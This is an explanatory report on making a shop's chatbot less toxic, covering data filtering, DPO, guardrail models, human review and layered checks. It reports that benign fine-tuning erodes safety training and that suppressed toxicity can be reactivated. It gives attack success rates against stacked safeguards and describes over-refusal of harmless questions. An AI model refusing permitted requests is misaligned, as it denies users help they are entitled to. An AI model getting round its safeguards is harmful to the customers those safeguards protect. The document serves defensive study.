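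*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shared filters for child sexual abuse material and bioweapon protocols because no developer benefits from having them in its data. Some developers do need toxic text, to teach their models to recognise abuse. This is another reason to doubt that the industry will agree on a common toxicity filter.

Heavy filtering may also become less attractive for reasons unrelated to safety. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough computing power the best models came from unfiltered data. They studied text quality, so their result doesn't show that unfiltered models avoid toxic language, but it suggests that deleting text can make a model worse overall.

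### Training a model how to reply

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to help the person who wrote it. The next step is supervised fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues say is meant to improve a model's ability to follow instructions and meet people's expectations. The creator collects prompts with good replies, and training raises the probability of each word in those replies. For example, an impatient third question about a kettle might be paired with a civil answer that repeats the returns address. The training data doesn't include examples of replies to avoid.

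Preference training adds the replies to avoid. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and learns straight from pairs of replies. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied it to toxicity by minimising this loss:

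$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The terms have these meanings:

- x is the prompt, y₊ the civil reply and y₋ the toxic one.
- π_θ is the model in training, and π_θ(y₊ | x) is the probability it gives to the civil reply.
- π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
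- β sets how strongly a change from the frozen copy counts. With a higher β, a smaller change is enough to bring the loss down, so the model tends to stay closer to its starting point.
- σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- 𝔼 is the average over all pairs.

At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training triples the probability of the civil reply to the kettle question and halves the probability of the insult. With β at 0.1, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 3 + log 2), or about 0.18, and the loss falls to about 0.61. The loss depends only on how the probabilities shift, so training can lower the loss without removing the model's ability to write the insult.

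Model creators have also changed their view of what makes a good reply. A stock refusal such as "I cannot fulfil your request" is easy to teach, but it doesn't help the user and encourages over-refusal. In Maini and colleagues' refusal dialogues, the assistant acknowledges the request without judging the user, declines it, gives a short reason and offers an alternative where one makes sense. The shop's policy is to reply in the same way to a customer who wants a hateful review. These safe partial answers are more useful, but the model has to write more about a hostile subject, so it has more chances to make mistakes.

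### How safety training wears off

Lee and colleagues examined how DPO had changed GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Its average toxicity score on very provocative prompts had fallen from 0.45 to 0.21, but the internal components that promote swear words and insults were almost unaltered. DPO had trained the model to avoid the internal states that activate these components, and the researchers could make it toxic again by reactivating them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) disputes part of this account, arguing that the focus on a few toxic neurons may oversimplify how safety training works. It is therefore uncertain where in the model the capacity for toxicity is, but there is fairly good evidence, at least for small models, that training suppresses it without removing it.

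Results after further training support the same conclusion. Maini and colleagues gave models safety training and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. The share of harmful requests that succeeded nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%, for the model with ordinary pretraining, but rose only slightly for the models that had seen rewritten pages and refusals during pretraining. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its product catalogue could weaken the model's safety training in the same way, even if the catalogue contains nothing offensive.

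Fine-tuning on toxic data is worse, and companies can do it by accident. Old customer-service chats, for example, may include staff losing their temper. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, tested whether filtering such data is enough. They fine-tuned three chatbots on harmless conversations mixed with toxic ones, which made up 30% of the data in an "offensive" set and 10% in a "specialized" set. The specialised conversations were harder to spot because the replies agreed with toxic remarks, expressed prejudice or ignored signs of distress. The researchers then counted toxic replies to toxic messages. These are the results for LLaMA-2-Chat, the largest of the three:

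| Fine-tuning data | Offensive | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic conversations | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic conversations left in | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Filtered with OpenAI's moderation tool | 38.0% | 53.0% |
| Filtered with Perspective | 29.0% | 51.7% |
| Filtered with the researchers' classifier | 28.2% | 44.1% |

Filtering alone never brought toxicity down to the level achieved with clean data for any of the three chatbots, partly because filters miss some toxic conversations. If 12,000 of 40,000 conversations are toxic and a filter catches 90% of them, the remaining 1,200 make up about 4% of the filtered data. Cheruvu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that 1% can be enough to make a chatbot toxic. The real filters often caught much less than 90%, and Perspective caught only 20% of the replies that ignored someone's distress.

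Optimus, the researchers' own method, keeps each flagged conversation but replaces its toxic reply with a civil one. It fine-tunes the model on the result, then uses DPO to train it to prefer the civil reply to the original. Replacement alone was enough for the two smaller chatbots. LLaMA-2-Chat also needed DPO, which brought toxicity below the clean-data level in every case but one, where it was 15.4% compared with 8.8% for clean data. In the specialised test, DPO without the replacement replies left 31% of replies toxic, compared with 3.2% for the full method.

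The researchers also compared a single stock reply with replies tailored to each conversation. They describe the overall differences as insignificant, but before the DPO step, LLaMA-2-Chat was more toxic with the tailored replies in all six comparisons. In the worst case, its toxicity rate was 27.5% with tailored replies and 7.3% with the stock reply. The tailored replies usually fitted the conversation at least as well as the stock reply, but a company that wants them should include the DPO step.

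The experiment used far more toxic data than most companies would have, and its models are now old. The classifier that judged the replies also missed about 40% of the toxic ones, so the true rates were probably higher for all the models. Even with these limitations, filtering is insufficient, because the filtered models did badly when judged by the same standard as the clean ones.

### What to ask for and what to test

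How much of this a company can act on depends on whether it trains the model, alters it or only uses it:

| Position | Evidence to request | Evidence to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Filters already applied to any data set it buys or downloads | Share of text removed, by dialect and group; human labels for a sample; toxicity and refusal rates of the finished model |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Whether the download includes safety training; test results without the creator's hosted guardrails | A human check of the fine-tuning data; results of the same tests before and after |
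| Buying access | Results for the exact version, by category and language; notice of updates; how long old versions stay available | A test based on its own policy, repeated after every update |

A creator training a model from scratch should remove the worst material from the training data, rewrite or keep much of the rest, and use preference training on examples of the toxicity it wants to prevent. It should choose between filters by comparing finished models, since the model that was ruder before preference training in Li and colleagues' work was the more polite one afterward. It can also publish a "data safety report card", as Maini and colleagues call it, which shows how the training text is distributed across harm scores and how often it contains harmful phrases. If others can download the model, the creator should fine-tune a copy on harmless data and test it again, because users will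 fine-tune the model too.

A company considering fine-tuning an open-weight model should first ask whether it needs to. A shop that only wants its assistant to know the returns policy can put the policy in the prompt, which leaves the model's safety training unchanged. If the company does fine-tune, people should read a sample of the training chats, including some that passed the toxicity filter, and replace bad replies with civil ones. A base model, which has had pretraining but little or no safety training, is a poor choice for a small company because the company would have to do the safety training itself.

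A company buying access can't verify much of what a supplier says about its data. It should still ask which kinds of toxic text the creator filtered and in which languages, because the answers help it decide what to test. If the creator filtered with a word list, for example, the company should check how the model handles messages about sexual health or gay customers. Good results on the company's own test matter more than a thorough account of the filter, and a supplier that won't give notice of updates is a worse choice than one that won't describe its data.

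Over-refusal is usually the easiest failure to notice. An assistant that declines to answer a harmless question like "How do I kill the limescale in my kettle?" is reacting to the word "kill." The shop can write pairs of messages that use the same alarming word with different meanings, and check that the assistant treats them differently. The shop should also swap identity terms in otherwise identical messages. If the assistant answers "my wife and I want a refund" when the customer is a man but not when the customer is a woman, the creator's data or safety training may have taught the model to treat mentions of gay people as unsafe.

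A model's failure to recognise slurs is harder to notice because its replies stay polite. If a customer reports that a driver used a slur, the assistant might thank her for the feedback and ask for her order number, when the shop's policy is to send such complaints to a person. Tests should include slurs, coded insults and quoted abuse in every language the shop serves, and should check both that the assistant recognises the abuse and that its own reply is civil. If the model doesn't recognise abuse, lowering its toxicity further won't help, and the shop needs a different model or a separate check to detect it.

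Regression after an update can take either form. An update meant to improve mathematics or coding involves more training, which Maini and colleagues' experiment suggests could weaken safety even if nobody intended it. The shop should keep a fixed set of test messages with the old model's replies, run the messages through the new version before customers see it, and have someone read the replies that changed. An average score can hide the problem, since a new version might refuse fewer harmless requests but insult more customers. If the new version fails, the shop can stay on the old one for as long as the supplier offers it.

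## Choosing guardrails and human review

Even a model that passes the shop's tests will occasionally insult a customer or ignore a slur that a customer is reporting. Guardrails and human reviewers are meant to catch these failures. Guardrails range from a list of banned words to a second language model that judges every reply. Checks that consider more context are generally slower and more expensive, although a larger model isn't always more accurate.

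### Before, after or during the reply

An input check can save the cost of generating a reply, and it lets the shop send a threat against a driver straight to security. To avoid delay, the shop can run the check while the model writes a reply, and discard the reply if the check flags the message.

Input checks run before the model responds, so they can only predict whether its response would be harmful. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, point out that models often answer a risky request with a harmless refusal or warning. An input check that blocks all such requests therefore also turns away people whom the model would have handled well. They studied models that accept images as well as text, but the argument applies equally to text alone. A customer who writes "Where's my refund, you stupid machine?" needs an answer about the refund, but an input check might give her an error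 message.

An output check matters more for an assistant that might be rude, and the check needs the conversation as well as the reply. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a case in which a user asked Microsoft's chatbot Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied, "it was made up". Without the user's question, there would be no basis for flagging that reply.

Many chatbots stream their replies, displaying each word as the model generates it. A check that waits for the complete reply would finish after the customer has already seen the text. The shop could hide the reply until the check is finished, or check and release it one sentence at a time. It could also monitor the text as it appears and cut the reply off when the score crosses a threshold, but the customer would already have read the beginning.

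*PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a monitor that uses the main model's internal activity instead of running a second model. Of the unsafe replies it detected, the monitor flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text and 92% within the first fifth. It slowed text generation by less than 3%, while running a separate large guard model raised the cost of the service to as much as 2.7 times the original. A shop can install such a monitor only if it runs the model itself. The monitor may also detect rudeness later, because an assistant can give the correct returns address and then add an insult. The shop's replies are only a few sentences long, so it is simpler and safer to hold each one back until an output check has finished.

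### Word rules and fixed-category classifiers

A word rule flags any text that contains a listed term. A pattern rule is slightly more flexible and can match "idiot", "idiots" and "idiotic" without matching "idiom". Both kinds of rule cost almost nothing to run and add no noticeable delay. They always treat the same text the same way, so an engineer can explain every block.

Rules work well for blocking a few slurs that the shop's assistant should never write. For rudeness in general, they have the same faults as word-list filters for training data. They would miss "Can you not read?", and a rule against "kill" would block the question about limescale. Someone also has to maintain a separate list for each language.

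A fixed-category classifier scores a text on each category its developer chose, such as hate or insults. The deployer can usually change the thresholds but can't add a category without retraining the classifier. These classifiers are usually fast and cheap to run, and they can recognise insults that no word list contains if their training data included similar ones. Salesforce warns that a negative result from its classifier means only that the model didn't detect toxicity, and that regional language makes detection less reliable.

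A company with enough labelled data may get the best accuracy by training its own classifier. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A small shop won't have that many labelled replies, but a large retailer might collect them within a year.

### How one sentence gets two verdicts

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether text is acceptable. Some have fixed categories, while others receive the deployer's written policy with each text, so the same model can apply different rules for different companies.

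Suppose a customer writes, "I'm such an idiot, I threw away the receipt," and the assistant answers, "You're not an idiot, lots of people do that. Your order number is enough." The reply is kind, but some customers might not want the assistant to repeat the word "idiot."

In online comments, "you" and "idiot" appear together mostly in insults, so a fixed-category classifier trained on those comments may mistake the shop's friendly reply for one. Suppose it gives the reply an insult score of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the shop would block the reply. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would let it through, along with any real insults that score 0.7. Llama Guard 3 might pass the reply, but only because it has no category for ordinary insults, so it might also pass "You're an idiot."

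A policy-reading guard model receives the reply, the conversation and the shop's policy against insults. It should send the reply, because the assistant is contradicting an insult. If the shop adds the rule "Never comment on a customer's intelligence," the same reply breaks that rule and should be rephrased, perhaps to "No problem, your order number is enough." The new rule changes the verdict on this reply without changing the threshold for all the others.

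Guard models should behave this way, but some partly ignore the policy. *LPG* (2026) tested models on texts that broke a policy, after deleting from the policy only the rules that the texts broke, which made the texts acceptable. DynaGuard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters that specialises in custom policies, changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of these cases. A general model half its size did so in 64%, or 82% when it could reason before answering. DynaGuard seems to have learned to treat some texts as unsafe regardless of the policy. Alloula and colleagues found a similar pattern in general-purpose models.

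Exceptions cause further mistakes. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote policies averaging about 20 rules each for 1,000 conversations and asked 15 systems to name every rule that a conversation broke. The best system, GPT-5.5, listed exactly the right rules in 54% of cases when the rules were independent. This fell to 35% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and to 13% when the researchers rewrote the policies in invented terminology. Naming every broken rule is harder than deciding whether to block a reply, so GPT-5.5 would probably make fewer mistakes in ordinary use. Still, the fall from 54% to 35% is a good reason to keep exceptions few and simple.

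The shop can run a small version of the *LPG* test on its own policy. It deletes one rule, sends replies that broke only that rule to the guard model, and checks whether the verdicts change. If they don't, the model is not really applying the rule, and rewording the rule probably won't help much.

### General language models as judges

Developers can also use a general language model as a guardrail by including the policy in its instructions and having it judge whether content complies. The model needs no special training, can process a long conversation, and can generate an explanation that helps a human reviewer.

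A larger judge model isn't necessarily better. On ToxicChat, a test built from real chatbot conversations, OpenAI reports an F1 of 81.0% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 79.9% for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. On OpenAI's own moderation test, the smaller model scored higher, at 82.9% to 79.8%. Both models are from 2025, so the comparison is more useful than the exact scores.

The price depends mainly on how much text the judge has to process. Suppose an application produces 50,000 replies a day, and for each one the judge processes a 500-token policy and a 500-token conversation (a token is a word or part of one). That is 50 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the judge would cost $50 a day, or $2,000 a day for an application with two million daily replies. Reasoning increases both the cost and the delay, although OpenAI argues that the flexibility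 of reasoning models sometimes justifies this.

### What guardrails would have caught in real failures

RealHarm is one of the few tests to use failures from real applications. Le Jeune and colleagues, who work at the AI-testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 reported incidents. They kept 68 in which enough of the conversation was public and the chatbot's behaviour could harm the company that deployed it. They also made a corrected version of each conversation, with better replies drafted by GPT-4o and edited by people.

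The researchers ran ten moderation systems on all 136 conversations. For comparison, they also gave three general language models a list of RealHarm's ten hazard categories and asked them to judge each conversation:

| System | Failures detected | Corrected conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 76% | 51% |
| LangChain Eval | 69% | 12% |
| Lakera | 56% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian | 50% | 25% |
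| Azure AI Content Safety | 49% | 1% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 43% | 18% |
| Mistral Moderation | 43% | 28% |
| ShieldGemma | 35% | 18% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 12% | 0% |
| Perspective API | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with the hazard list | 90% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the hazard list | 88% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the hazard list | 75% | 3% |

The paper gives false-positive rates of 0% to 46% for the ten systems, but these are the share of each system's flags that were wrong. The rates are 0% to 51% under the usual definition, which here is the share of the 68 corrected conversations that were wrongly flagged.

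On these figures, LLM Guard would be a poor choice for a shop without reviewers, because it flagged half of the acceptable conversations. Azure's service detected fewer failures but raised only one false alarm. OpenAI's tool and Perspective raised none, but each missed about nine in ten failures.

These results cover more than toxicity. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, and a toxicity classifier can't detect a discount that a chatbot invented, so Perspective's 10% isn't its detection rate for insults. The general models also had an advantage, because their instructions described the hazards in the test and they received whole conversations. Most of the moderation systems used their own categories and judged one message or turn at a time. The gap is better evidence for supplying a tailored policy and the full conversation than for choosing any particular model.

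The false-positive rates could be higher in live use. For systems that can't process a whole conversation, the researchers checked users' messages in the original conversations but not in the corrected ones. Some detections may therefore have been triggered by the user's words, and harmless user messages that look alarming could not produce false positives. With 68 failures, a single conversation changes a detection rate by 1.5 percentage points. Le Jeune and colleagues advise against treating RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark.

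Damage to reputation was the main harm in 87% of the incidents. Deployers left the system unchanged in 69% of them, patched it in 19%, and shut it down in 12%. The systems taken offline included Tay and a chatbot run by the delivery company DPD. The sample leaves out failures that companies kept private, so it probably overstates the share that damaged reputations.

The researchers attributed 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse by users and 9% to technical faults. Even a shop that expects few hostile customers should therefore test its guardrails, mainly on ordinary conversations.

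### Local slang and languages

Results in standard English are a poor guide to how a guardrail will perform in other languages and dialects. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, which tests guardrails on the languages of Singapore. It contains 1,341 texts in Singlish, a form of English that borrows from Malay, Tamil and the Chinese language Hokkien, along with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Three language models labelled the texts by majority vote, after the researchers checked that the models' labels agreed well with those of six fluent Singlish speakers.

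Many guardrails misclassified local exaggeration as literal. Singaporeans may say "jump down MRT track", a reference to the city's metro, to express frustration, but most of the guardrails flagged the phrase as serious self-harm. A company that routes such flags to a crisis team would end up referring people who are only frustrated.

These are some of the F1 scores on RabakBench. The figures for LionGuard 2, a classifier built for Singapore, come from Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*:

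| Guardrail | Singlish (%) | Tamil (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 73.8 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |

WildGuard did fairly well in Singlish but missed almost all the harmful text in Tamil. A company that tested it only in English would not discover this.

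The high scores are less impressive than they look because about 77% of the texts are unsafe, so a program that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 87%. The table is therefore good evidence of which guardrails miss many unsafe texts, but a deployer would need separate false-positive rates to choose between the better ones. Chua and colleagues also generated about a fifth of the Singlish texts by searching for mistakes in five guardrails, including Llama Guard 3 and the first LionGuard, which puts those five at a disadvantage.

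LionGuard 2 shows that a local classifier can need little computing power. An OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small classifier scores the embedding. The classifier takes up 3.2 megabytes, runs on an ordinary processor and takes less than two minutes to retrain. The Singapore government uses LionGuard 2 in its own systems, where it can check both inputs and outputs.

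Most of its accuracy comes from local data. With the same design, training on comments from Singaporean forums gave an average F1 of 80.3%, while training on public English data sets gave only 45.3%. Using both raised the score to 81.5%. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments lowered the score, perhaps because translation had removed some of the toxicity.

Tan and colleagues belong to the team that built RabakBench, and they labeled their training data with the same three language models used for that benchmark, so LionGuard 2 had an advantage on it. LionGuard 2 also depends on OpenAI's embedding model, so an update to that model could require retraining, and the deployer has to send every text to OpenAI. The approach is still promising for a deployer whose users speak a local variety of a language. A few thousand real messages from those users may be more useful than a much larger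 general data set.

### Small guard models

Many guard models have 7 billion to 27 billion parameters and generate their verdict one token at a time. Newer ones are designed to match their accuracy at a much smaller size. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 0.3 billion parameters that processes the text and all the labels together, then scores every label at once.

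In the developers' tests, GLiGuard averaged an F1 of 87.7% on users' prompts, compared with 89.4% for the best larger model, and 82.7% on responses, compared with 84.1%. It took 26 milliseconds to check a short text, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426. Few people would notice the difference in a text chat, but an extra 0.4 seconds before every answer could make a voice assistant feel slow. The saving in hardware matters to more companies, since on the same graphics processor GLiGuard could handle 133 texts a second and Qwen3Guard about eight.

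GLiGuard was weaker on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It scored 74.3% on the responses in that test, against 94.7% for WildGuard. Its developers say it is too sensitive to harmless trigger words, so the shop should try it on the limescale question before relying on it.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, deals with trigger words more directly. Its developers generated pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, so that the model couldn't learn to rely on alarming words alone. Across seven English benchmarks, the smaller of its two versions (0.8 billion parameters) had an average F1 of 90.9% and wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts. It checks only inputs, so it can't catch rude replies from an assistant.

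That version wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages such as Thai and Malay. A shop using it to serve customers in Hindi could block most of their harmless messages.

Both sets of results come from the developers, who chose the benchmarks and the competitors. Small differences in F1 may also reflect errors in the labels. The HaloGuard team reviewed many of the model's apparent mistakes and concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 77% of the misses. One benchmark, for example, labelled a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful, while HaloGuard's policy treats it as a harmless language exercise. That seems reasonable, but the company was judging its own product by its own policy. A one-point lead on such benchmarks is a poor reason to choose a guard model. The deployer should narrow the choice to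 two or three models that are fast enough and support the languages it needs, then compare them on its own examples.

### When people can review the output

Reviewers can approve text before users see it, decide what to do with flagged text, or read a sample afterwards. Approving every reply is rarely practical in live chat, so chat services usually have reviewers read only flagged and sampled replies.

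The number of reviewers needed on a given day is roughly:

$$R = \frac{N \times s \times t}{3600 \times h}$$

Here N is the number of replies a day, s the share that people review, t the seconds each review takes, and h the hours each person spends reviewing.

Suppose an application produces 50,000 replies a day. Assume that a reviewer needs a minute per reply, because the surrounding conversation matters, and can review for six hours a day. To estimate how many replies would reach the reviewers, the table uses the shares of harmless chatbot replies that three guard models flagged in *PGuard*'s tests on WildChat, a collection of real conversations:

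| What people review | Share of replies | Reviews a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 50,000 | 139 |
| Replies flagged by PolyGuard-Qwen | 10.4% | 5,210 | 15 |
| Replies flagged by Qwen3Guard-Gen | 3.9% | 1,970 | 6 |
| Replies flagged by WildGuard | 1.4% | 715 | 2 |

A service that runs seven days a week needs about 40% more staff than this, even before holidays and sickness. Toxic replies would add to the workload, since these rates cover only false alarms. If 2% of replies were toxic, a guard model that caught 90% of them would add 900 reviews a day, which would take two to three more people.

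The guard model with the fewest false alarms may not be the best choice. In the same tests, WildGuard's F1 was only 43% on one set of unsafe and safe responses, while Qwen3Guard-Gen's was 79%. With WildGuard, the shop might save four salaries but let through many more insults.

If the shop reviews only flagged replies, it won't find what the guardrail missed, so someone should also read a random sample of the unflagged replies. Reading 200 replies at a minute each takes a little over three hours, which a small company could manage once a week.

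Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly when most flags are false alarms. Someone who has approved 50 harmless replies in a row may approve the next one without reading it properly. The shop can check for this by mixing in a few replies whose correct verdict it already knows. It can also have two people judge some of the same cases. If they often disagree, the policy probably needs clearer examples.

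Reviewing toxic content can harm the people who do it. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators in the United States who said the job had damaged their mental health. They had to look at violent images and videos, which are usually much worse than anything in a shop's chat logs. But reading threats and insults for hours can be distressing too, especially for someone who belongs to the group under attack. Asking gay employees to judge every homophobic slur may improve the decisions, but it also gives those employees the most distressing work.

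A company should limit the hours anyone spends reviewing abusive text, rotate the task and offer counselling. Chua and colleagues let their annotators opt out of sensitive tasks, and an employer can do the same if it doesn't penalize anyone for refusing. A company that can't afford these protections should send fewer cases to human reviewers, even if that means a narrower application or more automatic blocking.

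### Matching the check to the application

A deployer should first rule out unsuitable checks, usually those that don't support the users' languages or take too long. It can then test the rest on its own examples and pick the cheapest one that performs well enough. Determined users can get around any of these checks, so an application likely to attract them also needs specialist security testing.

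Many applications meet several of the conditions below and will need more than one kind of check:

| Condition in the application scope | Suitable check | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Staff write every possible answer in advance | One human review before launch | Later edits that nobody reviews |
| A few words must never appear in replies | Word rules on the output | Quotations and insults that use ordinary words |
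| Replies must arrive almost at once, as in a voice assistant | Small fixed-category classifier or guard model | False alarms on harmless trigger words |
| The company's definition of toxicity is unusual, or users often quote abuse | Policy-reading guard model that receives the conversation | Rules and exceptions that the model ignores |
| Users write in local slang or mix languages | Classifier trained on local text, or a multilingual guard model tested on it | Good English results that hide failures elsewhere |
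| The system processes text overnight | General language model as judge, with the full policy | The cost of long conversations and reasoning |
| Long replies appear word by word | Streaming monitor, or a check on each sentence before release | Insults near the end of a reply |
| The company publishes a small number of texts | Human approval of each text | Reviewers who approve without reading |
| Users may be in crisis | Output check, with immediate handover to a trained person | Silent blocks, and exaggeration that looks like a real risk |

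## Combining layers, setting thresholds and testing the result

None of the guardrails in the RealHarm comparison caught every failure, so a deployer may want a second check to catch what the first one misses. If either check can block an answer, fewer toxic answers will get through, but the system will also block more acceptable ones. The second check will probably miss many of the same toxic answers as the first. If the system blocks only answers that both checks flag, it can let through more toxic answers than it would with one check.

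### Two checks with independent errors

Suppose an application produces 100,000 answers a day, of which 200 (0.2%) are toxic and 99,800 are acceptable. Used alone, a first check with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would let 40 toxic answers through and block 998 acceptable ones. A second check with a detection rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 2%, also used alone, would let 60 toxic answers through and block 1,996 acceptable ones.

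If either check may block an answer, a toxic answer gets through only when both miss it. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one check makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The chance that both miss is then the product of their miss rates. With d₁ and d₂ for the detection rates and f₁ and f₂ for the false-positive rates, the combined rates are:

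$$D_{either} = 1 - (1 - d_1)(1 - d_2) \qquad F_{either} = 1 - (1 - f_1)(1 - f_2)$$

The combined detection rate is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 94%, so 12 toxic answers pass. The false-positive rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%, so the system blocks about 2,974 acceptable answers.

If both checks must agree before the system blocks anything, the formulas are simpler:

$$D_{both} = d_1 d_2 \qquad F_{both} = f_1 f_2$$

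Detection falls to 56% and the false-positive rate to 0.02%. The system now blocks only about 20 acceptable answers, but 88 toxic ones pass, more than twice as many as with the first check alone.

### Why checks miss the same answers

Errors are rarely independent. Suppose the second check still catches 70% of all toxic answers, but only 35% of those that the first check missed. It then catches 14 of those 40, and 26 toxic answers pass instead of 12. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula, where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

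$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two checks have miss rates of 0.2 and 0.3 and both miss 26 of 200 toxic answers, the correlation between their misses is about 0.38. If the misses were independent, both checks would be expected to miss only 12. A moderate correlation is therefore enough to more than double the number that get through when either check can block an answer. The same overlap helps a system that blocks an answer only when both checks flag it. The second check catches 126 of the 160 toxic answers that the first one catches, so 74 pass instead of the 88 expected with independent misses.

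Checks trained on similar data share errors because the data has the same gaps and mistaken labels. If raters marked veiled insults as harmless in a popular data set, every classifier trained on it will tend to pass them. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that if an input check can't read Telugu written in Latin letters, an output check probably can't either. Some answers are also hard for any check to judge, such as "Well done for finding the on switch", which can be an insult or a compliment depending on the conversation.

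Combining the two best models may not help much, because they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same company or have the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors. Combining different kinds of check is more promising. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier based on word frequencies and a small neural model shared only 23% of their errors when the test prompts resembled the training data.

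How much a vote among models helps depends on how much their mistakes overlap. *Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere* (2026), a study of Facebook comments on news, used a majority vote of three models to label hostility and other reactions. On about 200 comments, the vote matched the human label 96.0% of the time, while each model alone matched it 84.0% to 87.5% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often repeated a shared mistake.

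Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layered safeguards against an automated attacker that kept rewriting its prompts. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. Against a stack of six, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 65% for its best member alone, but the rate expected from measuring each safeguard separately was 47%. Most of these safeguards did very little on their own, and neither the pairs nor the stack included the strongest one, a guard model. Impatient customers don't search for weaknesses the way an attacker does, so a shop's checks may combine better than these did.

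A deployer needs answers that people have labelled to measure the overlap. Some statistical methods estimate error rates from how often checks agree, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that they typically assume independent errors and fail when models share errors. If both checks pass an answer, they may be wrong for the same reason.

### Weighing a miss against a wrongful block

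Whether the second check is worth adding depends on how much worse a toxic answer is than a wrongful block. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compares moderation models by their average cost per text:

$$R = (1 - \pi)F + \pi \lambda M$$

Here π is the base rate, F the false-positive rate, M the miss rate, and λ the number of wrongful blocks that would be as bad as one miss. Multiplied by 100,000 answers, the formula gives these daily costs, measured in wrongful blocks:

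| Arrangement | Toxic answers that pass | Acceptable answers blocked | Cost if λ = 10 | Cost if λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 200 | 0 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| First check alone | 40 | 998 | 1,398 | 4,998 |
| Either may block, independent errors | 12 | 2,974 | 3,094 | 4,174 |
| Either may block, shared misses | 26 | 2,974 | 3,234 | 5,574 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 88 | 20 | 900 | 8,820 |
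| Both must agree, shared misses | 74 | 20 | 760 | 7,420 |

A shop that would accept ten wrongful blocks to prevent one insult (λ = 10) should block an answer only when both checks flag it. Blocking when either check flags it would be worse than having no check, because toxic answers are so rare that the false alarms would outweigh the insults caught. If the shop would accept 100 wrongful blocks (λ = 100), blocking when either check flags an answer is the best choice, provided the checks' errors are independent. But if the second check catches only 35% of the first one's misses, the shop should use the first check alone.

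If either check can block an answer on its own, adding the second stops 28 more toxic answers but also blocks 1,976 more acceptable ones. It is therefore worth adding only if missing a toxic answer is at least 71 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one. If the checks tend to miss the same toxic answers, the second stops only 14 more, and the ratio rises to 141. The table assumes that false alarms remain independent. If the checks also tended to share false alarms, letting either one block would wrongly block fewer acceptable answers than the table shows, and requiring both to agree would wrongly block more.

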